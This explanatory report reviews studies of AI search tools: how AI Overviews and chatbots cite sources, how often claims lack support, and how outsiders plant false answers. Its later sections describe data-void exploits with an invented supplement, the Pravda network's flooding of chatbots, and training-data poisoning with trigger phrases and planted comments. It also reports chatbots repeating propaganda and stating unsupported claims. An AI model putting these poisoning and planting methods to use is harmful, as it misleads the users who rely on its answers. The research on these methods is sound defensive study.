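When pages conflict, an AI search tool can rely on the least reliable one. A few hours before the boxers Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua fought in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It cited several pages, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed that he had won. The other pages had no result to report because the fight hadn't happened yet, so only the satirical post answered the question.

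A page can also conflict with what the model learned in training. Models often follow the page, especially when instructed to, but sometimes they don't, as in Google's error about Yo-Yo Ma's place in a hall of fame.

### What Google's summaries cite

Xu and colleagues studied a single product, AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they collected queries trending on Google in the United States and ran 55,393 searches, each in a fresh browser with no history. They saved every summary, the pages it cited and all the links on the first page of results.

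An AI summary appeared on 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for all others. Questions beginning with "how" got a summary 84.3% of the time.

The overall rate is a poor guide to Google searches in general, because half of the trending queries were about sport and many were just two or three words long. In a more representative sample of real queries, Grossman and colleagues found summaries on 51.5%. For political queries, summaries appeared on only 7.5% of Xu and colleagues' searches but 93.8% of Grossman and colleagues'. Grossman and colleagues asked what individual American politicians are known for, which is a settled question with plenty of material, while trending political queries tend to concern that day's news. Google appears to be more cautious about recent events than about politics itself.

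The summaries cited 61,212 pages in total, with a median of eight per summary. YouTube was the most cited site, with 5.5% of citations, followed by Wikipedia (4.4%), Facebook and Instagram (3.7% each) and USA Today (2.8%).

On average, 29.8% of the domains that a Google summary cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, and only 31.5% were among the first five links. Xu and colleagues conclude that Google selects sources for its summaries differently from its ordinary results. Google's "query fan-out", which runs extra queries, could produce the same pattern without a separate ranking system, because those queries would return pages that the original one did not. The cited domains missing from the first page scored slightly higher on the researchers' credibility scale than those that appeared on it.

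### More credible than ordinary results, or less?

Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than those on the rest of the results page. Aral, Li and Zuo had found the opposite in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026).

Aral and colleagues ran the same 11,372 English queries on Google in autumn 2024 and again in the second half of 2025. They simulated searches from seven countries in the first year and 243 in the second, collecting 2.8 million results. AI Overviews spread from seven countries to 229, and in the United States the share of queries with a summary rose from 42% to 67%. For queries about Covid, it rose from 1% to 66%. The researchers link the Covid increase to an order by President Trump in January 2025 that ended government efforts against misinformation online. Half of other health queries already had summaries in 2024, so Google had clearly been treating Covid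 as a special case. But the study compared only two periods about a year apart, so it can't show when or why Google changed its policy.

They also found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. Both differences were statistically significant, but with so many results, even small differences would be.

The two studies measured credibility differently. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that sorts news sources into high, medium and low credibility, and combined medium and low into one group. Xu and colleagues used a continuous score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. On this scale, Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

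These measures can rank the same two lists in opposite orders. Suppose one list has sources scoring 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40, and another has three sources scoring 0.70 each. The first list has the higher average, 0.77 against 0.70. But if sources scoring below 0.60 count as low-credibility, a third of the first list is low-credibility and none of the second is.

The ratings also differ in how many sources they cover. Media Bias/Fact Check rates only 18.7% of the domains in the AI Overviews that Aral and colleagues studied, so their result leaves out the rest. The continuous score covers 60.4% of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected.

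The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, however. When Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual accuracy, AI Overviews still came out ahead. (With a measure based on how news sites link to each other, there was no significant difference.) The result depended much more on which ordinary links they compared the summaries with:

| Ordinary links in the comparison | Average score, AI Overview sources | Average score, ordinary links |
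|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The scores for AI Overviews change slightly from row to row because each comparison uses only queries with rated links on both sides.

Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links per results page, and half of them led to social media and video platforms. AI Overviews compare well with that full list, but most people never scroll to the end of it. Grossman and colleagues, who used the same data service as Aral and colleagues, recorded only about nine ordinary results per query. If Aral and colleagues' lists were about that short, their comparison was closer to the middle rows of the table, where the difference is small and changes direction. The studies also used different queries, countries and dates, and Google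 changed its model between them.

AI Overviews probably cite sites about as credible as the first few links a reader would otherwise have clicked. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the AI Overviews sources rated by Media Bias/Fact Check had medium or low credibility, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search and 15.0% in Gemini.

### Do the cited pages contain the claims?

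Xu and colleagues had a language model split the summaries into 98,020 individual claims and check each one against the full text of the pages the summary cited. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0% lacked support. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, either because a page contradicted the claim or because the pages disagreed with one another. The text the researchers retrieved did not address the other 7.0%.

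One summary described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another summary included the claim that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticketing site AXS. That could be true, but none of the summary's sources mentioned AXS.

The researchers checked 100 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had overstated the support for a claim. Still, the 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, so a claim that came from a video counted as unsupported. If every unsupported claim in a summary that linked to one of these sites was on the missing page, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts were also a problem,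 because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

The method was lenient in that it counted a claim as supported if any cited page contained it, even when the link beside the sentence led to a different page. Oumi gave its checker only the linked passages and found support for just 67% of claims.

If 11% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim. At 5.3%, the chance is about 42%. The summaries in the study averaged 13 claims. At the higher rate, the same formula gives a 78% chance that a summary of that length contains an unsupported claim, but only 58% of the summaries did. The errors clustered in certain summaries, including 64 in which no claim had support. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the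 rest of that answer.

Better sources do not solve this problem, because the tool chooses pages and writes the answer in separate steps. In most of the failures, the cited pages did not mention the claim. The model may have added it from memory, or taken it from a live data feed or an uncited page. More reputable pages would not have contained it either. A model can also misread a good page, as one did with Artemis II.

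Averages by topic from Xu and colleagues suggest some connection between source quality and citation support, so their description of the two as "largely independent" may be a little too strong. Health summaries had fairly credible sources, scoring 0.737, and the highest support rate, at 94.8%. Shopping summaries had less credible sources, scoring 0.619, and a support rate of 85.9% even excluding queries about live product listings. But science summaries had a lower support rate than health summaries, at 91.8%, even though their sources were the most credible, scoring 0.769.

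Other tests have found weaker support. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit of medical answers in which even a leading system left about 30% of claims unsupported. Journalists in the EBU and BBC test found serious sourcing problems in 31% of news answers. These figures can't be compared directly with the 11%, because medical claims are harder to source than sports results and the journalists graded whole answers.

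An answer may also sound surer than its sources. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched than when it answered from memory. Confident words such as "always" and "never" also fell, by about 30%, although the researchers describe the search answers as keeping their confident language. The balance therefore shifted towards certainty by less than their summary suggests. They also did not compare the tone of each answer with that of its own sources, so the loss of caution might sometimes be justified, for example when the model has found a date on a reliable page.

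### The same question in another tool

Different search tools usually draw on different pages to answer the same question. Grossman and colleagues measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that appear in both of two lists divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists of nine pages with three in common contain 15 different pages, so their similarity is 3/15, or 0.2. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three.

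Xu and colleagues found that about 70% of the domains in a summary also appear on the results page. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Xu and colleagues counted whole websites and all 32 or so links, while Grossman and colleagues counted exact pages among about nine results. For example, a summary and a results page may both link to the BBC but to different articles.

Many pages can answer the same question, so low overlap doesn't prove that a tool chose its sources poorly. By another measure of similarity, ordinary Google and Bing results had less in common with each other than Google's ordinary results had with those of its AI tools.

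The tools also differ in the kinds of site they cite. Huang and colleagues sent 11,000 real queries to several systems and found that GPT-4o mini with search took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference works and 0.1% from social media and forums. For AI Overviews, the shares were about 10% and 8.5%. *User First Intelligence* (Pagadala, 2026), an analysis of search-marketing data, found a similar contrast for one category of question in 13 countries. Video and community sites made up a median of 14.0% of citations in Google's search products, but 0.6% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and the Gemini chatbot. Gemini's figure is probably low because Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all block Google-Extended, as Grossman and colleagues' data show.

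The credibility of cited sources also varies between chatbots. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that 86% of the sources Perplexity cited were credible and 0.7% were non-credible, while GPT-4o had the highest share of non-credible sources on the war in Ukraine. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) compared Chinese-language summaries from Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu. Baidu's summaries drew on fewer sites and concentrated much more heavily on a few of them.

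The tool can also determine whether a reader gets a verdict or a summary of the debate. Grossman and colleagues asked 1,000 debate questions, such as whether armies should use robots. A third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

### The same question in other words

Grossman and colleagues also tested how far the sources depend on details that shouldn't matter. They ran 100 queries twice at the same moment. Then they made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or "United States" to "U.S.", or adding a question mark. The table shows how similar the two source lists were on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most weight on the top of each list.

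| System | Same query twice | Before and after a cosmetic edit |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.50 |

AI Overviews were the most sensitive to wording. Gemini's sources changed about as much when the same query was repeated as when it was reworded, so nearly all of its variation was random. When the sources changed more, the text of the answer did too, with a correlation of 0.62 for AI Overviews.

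When a query in Xu and colleagues' study produced summaries on two different days, the cited pages were identical in only 0.24% of cases. Some change is desirable because trending stories develop quickly, but someone who repeats a search may not find the source they saw before.

An AI search tool can draw on different sources and still give the same message. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) took 118 questions about pregnancy and baby care and asked each in a neutral, a positive and a negative form. For example, they asked whether infants can have juice, whether juice is safe for infants and whether it is unsafe. They found no significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the AI Overview. The result was close to the threshold for significance (p = 0.08), so a larger test might have found a modest effect. Medical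 advice on such questions is also fairly settled, so a tool has less room to agree with the user than it would on a political topic.

Changing the language has a much larger effect. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that health queries in English mostly led to American and international institutions, even when they came from countries with their own health authorities. When the queries were in the local language, the share of local institutions was 3.5 times as high in Japan and Singapore and 13.5 times as high in South Korea. This can matter even when every source is accurate. A parent in Seoul who asks in English when a baby needs its next vaccine could get the American schedule instead of the Korean one.

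### Pages that a machine wrote

AI search tools cite some pages that were written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary websites. They then ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. Pangram flagged about 16% of these pages. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

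The true share of AI-written pages is probably higher. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages were AI-written. This estimate is rough because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

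An AI-written page can be accurate, but it may also contain another model's hallucination. If a search tool cites that page, the link makes it look as if someone had checked the claim. A reader who follows the link will find the claim there and may take that as confirmation. Familiar sites offer some protection, because the 25 domains that the tools cited most accounted for only 2.9% of the AI-written pages.

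Ranking models might make the problem worse. Grossman and colleagues cite several experiments in which AI retrieval systems favoured AI-written text. Those systems chose from a limited set of documents, so the preference may not exist in products that search the whole web, or in newer ranking models. We can't tell from Allaham and Diakopoulos' figures whether it does without knowing what share of the relevant pages on the web are AI-written. If that share is also 16%, the tools show no preference overall. The large gap between Copilot and ChatGPT does suggest that how a tool selects pages makes a difference.

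### Pregnancy and baby care

In April 2025, Hu and colleagues ran 1,508 Google queries about pregnancy and baby care, a subject on which a wrong answer can do real harm. Of these, 84% produced an AI Overview. In 322 cases, Google also showed a featured snippet, a passage copied from a single web page and shown near the top of the results, so the researchers could compare two prominent answers to the same question.

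The two answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases. They gave different numbers in 18.7% of pairs and contradicted each other directly in only 1.8%. Another 11.8% differed in some other important way, such as how serious a risk was. One of the direct contradictions was about whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage. When the answers were inconsistent, at least one was wrong or incomplete, but the comparison doesn't show how often it was the AI Overview.

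Only 11% of the AI Overviews and 7% of the snippets included advice to consult a doctor or other professional. There is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice. A question about how long baby acne lasts may not, and readers would soon ignore a warning that appeared under every answer. But answers about medicines or symptoms should include this advice.

The researchers also rated the credibility of the most common sites. Nearly half of the citations in AI Overviews and snippets went to sites with medium or low credibility, but the medium group included Wikipedia, charities and healthcare providers. The low group, made up of shops and social media, accounted for 17% of citations in AI Overviews and 35% of ordinary links.

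The code of the results pages contained another 157 AI Overviews that were hidden from users. These were less relevant to the question and often contained material opposing abortion or vaccination. Google therefore seems to filter out some poor summaries before anyone sees them.

Google has replaced the model behind AI Overviews since these tests. In Xu and colleagues' later study, citations supported health claims more often than claims on any other topic, but 5.2% of health claims still lacked support. At that rate, an answer with ten health claims has about a 41% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, if the claims are independent.

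### When someone else picks the evidence

If a model's main weakness is finding the right pages, it should do much better when it is given them. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using claims already assessed by the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They asked 15 models to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. The main comparison used 6,137 claims. They scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the six ratings equal weight. To score well, a model must assign each rating correctly and also find the claims that received it.

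When fact-checking from memory alone, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, and models that reason step by step scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. GPT-4o's gain is large, at half the scale, though Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls the improvement moderate. The Gemini models scored lower with search than without it and almost never gave a link.

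The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. GPT-4o scored 0.90. Scores rose by an average of 233% across all the models.

In this experiment, though, the models mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary of the right article was among those supplied at least 96% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that models will usually follow a reliable page over their own memory when instructed to, but not that they can weigh good evidence and reach a sound judgement of their own. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may need less help.

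Curated evidence also exists only where someone has compiled it, so it can't help with a rumour that started this morning. It suits subjects with an official source much better. For example, a pension chatbot that could search only the British government's website would not have found the older Which? article that gives the pension age as 66.

Whoever chooses the approved sources also introduces bias, even if they choose carefully. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, nearly 99% of the sources that OpenAI's search models cited were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but the sources leaned left. The researchers measured lean by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared each site more on Twitter. If Democrats share highly rated sites more often, a list chosen purely for credibility would also lean left by this measure. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources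 than ordinary search results did. The two findings are compatible because the first places a tool's sources on a political scale, while the second compares them with ordinary search results.

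## Can outsiders plant a false answer?

Most AI search tools have no approved list of sources, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of influencing an answer. Text that enters a model's training data can change its weights, and a page that a search tool retrieves can change the answer to a particular question.

Planting a false answer in training data is slow, because the text has to pass the developer's filters and can take effect only in the next model. If it works, it affects even people who never use web search, and it leaves no link for them to inspect. A false web page can affect a chatbot's answers as soon as a search engine has found it, but the page usually appears among the citations.

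### Questions that few pages answer

A planted page is more likely to change a chatbot's answer in a data void, a topic with few reliable pages, because few pages compete with it or contradict it. By contrast, a page claiming that the British state pension age is 60 would have little effect. It would have to outrank the government's website and dozens of newspapers, and if a tool did retrieve it, the other pages would contradict it.

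*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Ulvexa", a supplement that doesn't exist. A seller invents the name, publishes a few pages praising the product and recommends it in a forum for parents. When a parent asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for children, the chatbot searches for a word that only the seller has used. It turns the pages it finds into a confident paragraph, whereas an ordinary results page would show the parent an odd mix of blogs and no medical source.

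A void can also form around a real event. After the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information. Even a well-covered subject can have a void under one particular wording. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned separate sets of pages, although both concerned the same scandal.

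Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids and published one page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in a sceptical, neutral or excited tone. The planted material or a link to it appeared in 31% of answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on sites that search engines could find more easily, so it must have been much lower for pages on the most obscure sites. A sceptical tone helped only slightly, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences between tones or between chatbots.

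The 31% includes bare links and answers that came with a warning. Chatbots warned the user about only 26.8% of the planted content they used or cited, so about 22% of all answers passed it on without a warning. These rates apply to people who already have the planted term in mind. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children would probably never see Ulvexa.

Ordinary businesses also adjust their websites for AI answers, as they have long done for search engine rankings. The newer practice is called generative engine optimisation. Guerra and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adding citations to fifth-ranked pages increased their presence in AI answers by up to 115%. That is the best result for pages that started from a low position, so most businesses can expect a smaller gain.

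Guerra and colleagues found that five of 15 page features proposed in earlier research significantly improved a page's chances of retrieval and citation, including statistics and references to other sources. These features help readers when used honestly, but a dishonest seller can add them too. On a popular question such as which running shoes to buy, many companies optimise their pages, so their efforts partly cancel out. The maker of an obscure product may have no competitor, and can slant an answer without publishing anything false.

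### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it began in April 2022 and has grown to cover 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day.

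Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably meant for AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report from March 2025, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The audit tested 15 false claims with three styles of prompt, which infoDOCKET (2025) describes as an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 48.2% debunked the claim and 18.2% were inconclusive, according to The Decoder.

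The third style tests whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, which is a different risk from misleading someone who asks in good faith. NewsGuard told DW that about 16% of answers to neutral and leading questions were wrong, a figure it has not published. If that is the rate for those two styles and each style made up a third of the prompts, the malicious prompts must have succeeded nearly 70% of the time.

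The audit also can't show that the Pravda network put the claims into the chatbots' answers, because the network copies its articles from other sites, where a chatbot could have found the same claims. NewsGuard's Sadeghi (2025) acknowledges in *AI and Data Voids* that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian disinformation from other unreliable sources. The chatbots had improved since March, though. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that they failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-responses as failures. The March figures add up to about 52% on a similar basis.

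The evidence of intent is suggestive but indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard links him to a separate operation, Storm-1516, and someone in his position has a reason to exaggerate.

### Grooming or a shortage of better pages?

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or grading rules, and for grouping answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also tested another explanation, that chatbots cite Pravda sites when they find little else.

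In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, from Manchester and from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links. All 34 responded to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The researchers reason that if Russia had successfully groomed the chatbots, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to broad questions too.

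This is good evidence about retrieval but weak evidence about training, because a model that had learned a claim from Pravda articles would repeat it without a link, and a count of links would miss it. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. The study can't show where those false answers came from.

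Answers that did not endorse a claim could still mislead. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without endorsing the claim, a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

The two sides partly agree, because NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, blames the same gaps in the commentary *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and so does Sadeghi. When NewsGuard asked about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists covered heavily, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a false story that Russia had killed a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen in Ukraine. Hansen was invented, and before the story spread, the name turned up little except an obscure 19th-century immigrant. Sadeghi also points to tests in which chatbots were particularly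 likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have fewer reliable pages.

Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin articles in bulk whether or not Western media cover the topic. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. Either way, an answer about an obscure claim deserves more suspicion than one about a famous event.

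Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Wack and others also studied the effect of adding a reliable source. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of 2,268 responses and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the claim was true. Models rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the others.

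Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which newspapers are also more likely to cover, so some of that gap may come from other reporting. But the models used the specific vocabulary of fact checks that were available when they were trained, which suggests they learned from the fact checks themselves. Both corrections and propaganda therefore seem able to influence a model's answers through its training data.

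### NewsGuard's monitor over time

NewsGuard's False Claim Monitor is the longest-running measure of how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Each round tests the leading chatbots on a new set of claims. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) gives the figures for August 2024 and August 2025, and *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) gives those for June 2025. *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025) covers July, and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (NewsGuard, 2026) has the latest public rate. Except for July, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

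| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not public | Not public |

NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but the public page for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) gives no rate. The later audit of pro-China claims found a rate of 24% in English, but it covers only one subject.

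NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false information in 35% of responses in August 2025, nearly double the 18% of a year earlier. The share of responses that debunked the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, because chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they did 31% of the time the year before. Among only the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%.

NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about recent events began to answer them from whatever they found, including unreliable sites. This is plausible, but the claims NewsGuard tested also changed from round to round, and the two effects can't be separated in its results.

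Each round tests only ten claims, so the choice of claims strongly affects the rate. A single claim that fooled every chatbot every time would add ten points. Between July and August 2025 the rate rose by 15 points, almost as much as in the whole year. NewsGuard suggested that July had been easy because there was less breaking news, which gave fact-checkers time to keep up. The drop from 35% in August 2025 to 28% in January 2026 is also not a clean comparison, because the January round included DeepSeek and the August round did not.

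Scores for individual chatbots are less certain still. Euronews (2025) reports that rates of false answers in August 2025 ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. Each rate comes from only 30 answers (ten claims in three styles of prompt), so Claude's 10% is three false answers. A gap as large as the one between Claude and Pi probably reflects a real difference, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers, which could be chance.

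The prompts again include leading questions and malicious requests, so the monitor is more a stress test than an estimate of how often ordinary users get false news. Tests by others found much lower rates of repeated falsehoods, such as 3% in the fact-check study and 5% in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* explains that the company sells AI developers custom testing and a database of false claims. A high failure rate helps to sell both, so NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results.

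### Poisoned training documents

Poisoning is the deliberate addition of harmful text to training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models.

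Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The poisoning was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger phrase appeared, and then produce gibberish. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on every size of model. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

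Souly and colleagues did not test any false facts, so their result does not show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot repeat a lie, though it is sometimes taken to mean that. Their other main experiment during pre-training used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. A trigger phrase is like a data void in the training data, because hardly any other text shows the model what should follow it. A false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with many true statements, so planting one would probably take far more documents.

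They also did not test whether the effect survives post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. A model with 13 billion weights is small by commercial standards, so the finding that size makes no difference may not hold for the largest models.

In experiments, planting false facts has taken more text and had weaker effects. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave models extra training on documents written to support a false fact. The models typically began to treat it as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible facts took more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a test of 40 false facts on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The model's acceptance rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The researchers controlled the extra training in both cases, and documents scattered through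 a full set of training data would probably have less effect.

An outsider would also have to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated posting comments on public web pages and passing them through the filters of one open training set. They estimated that a comment attempted on a random page had a 0.13% chance of ending up in the data. At about that rate, an outsider would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents in, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They may have overestimated the chance, because they could not see every website's protection against spam.

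Graf and colleagues then trained small models on planted text that favoured one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, the highest dose of planted text raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. After post-training on clean data, the preference fell to 54.0%, only 2.6 points higher than in a model without the planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. If larger models continue to keep less of the effect, planted preferences may be weaker still in commercial chatbots, but some of those are thousands of times larger than the models tested, so the result is only a hint.

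Waight and colleagues' work on Chinese state media suggests that repetition on a much larger scale can still slant a model, though nothing indicates that the state wrote the articles for AI models. Influencing a model through its training data therefore looks more realistic for a government that controls a country's press than for a company with a few hundred pages.

### What companies do about it

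Developers can remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers excluded websites listed as known disinformation sources. They also filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. They knew of no earlier developers who had done this. Meta told NPR that it filters its training data but did not explain how. Graf and colleagues recommend separating readers' comments from the rest of a page, because current filters mostly judge each document as a whole.

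Blocking particular websites is less effective because the Pravda network keeps adding new ones and the same claims appear elsewhere. NewsGuard sells AI companies a product called FAILSafe, which lists debunked claims as well as sites. This could help catch a known claim on a new site, but not a claim that nobody has checked yet.

Some fixes cover only the questions that testers asked. After NPR told Microsoft which searches had produced false AI summaries, those searches stopped producing summaries. Google said it had updated some of its answers too. Neither change would necessarily help someone who asked about a similar claim.

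OpenAI pointed NPR to its published rules, under which its models should rely on evidence from reliable sources, and Anthropic said it designs Claude to note when sources conflict. These measures can help when a planted page competes with good ones. They are less useful in a data void, where the model may not find any reliable sources or any conflict between the sources it does find.

In a data void, a warning or an admission of ignorance would help more. Search engines show warning banners on such searches, but Alyukov and colleagues note that they do so inconsistently. A chatbot asked about Ulvexa could reply that it had found only the seller's own pages. In NewsGuard's tests, however, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

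## Do people trust the answers as much as they deserve?

A false answer about an invented supplement does harm only if a parent believes it or acts on it. Surveys suggest that most people are wary of what chatbots tell them, but in experiments people usually accept a chatbot's answer, even when it is wrong, and rarely check its sources. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys measure attitudes to chatbots in general, while the experiments measure how people treat a particular answer.

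### What people say

About half of US adults use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. About four in ten adults use them to search for information, and 13% use them to get news. Six in ten adults read AI summaries, and another one in ten are not sure whether they do.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports an international survey in which 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall 20% is close to the non-users' 17% because only about 10% of people use chatbots for news in a given week.

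Good experiences may have raised users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more willing to try them. The Reuters Institute leans towards the second explanation, but a single survey can't establish which is right. A third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to assess how reliable a news source is.

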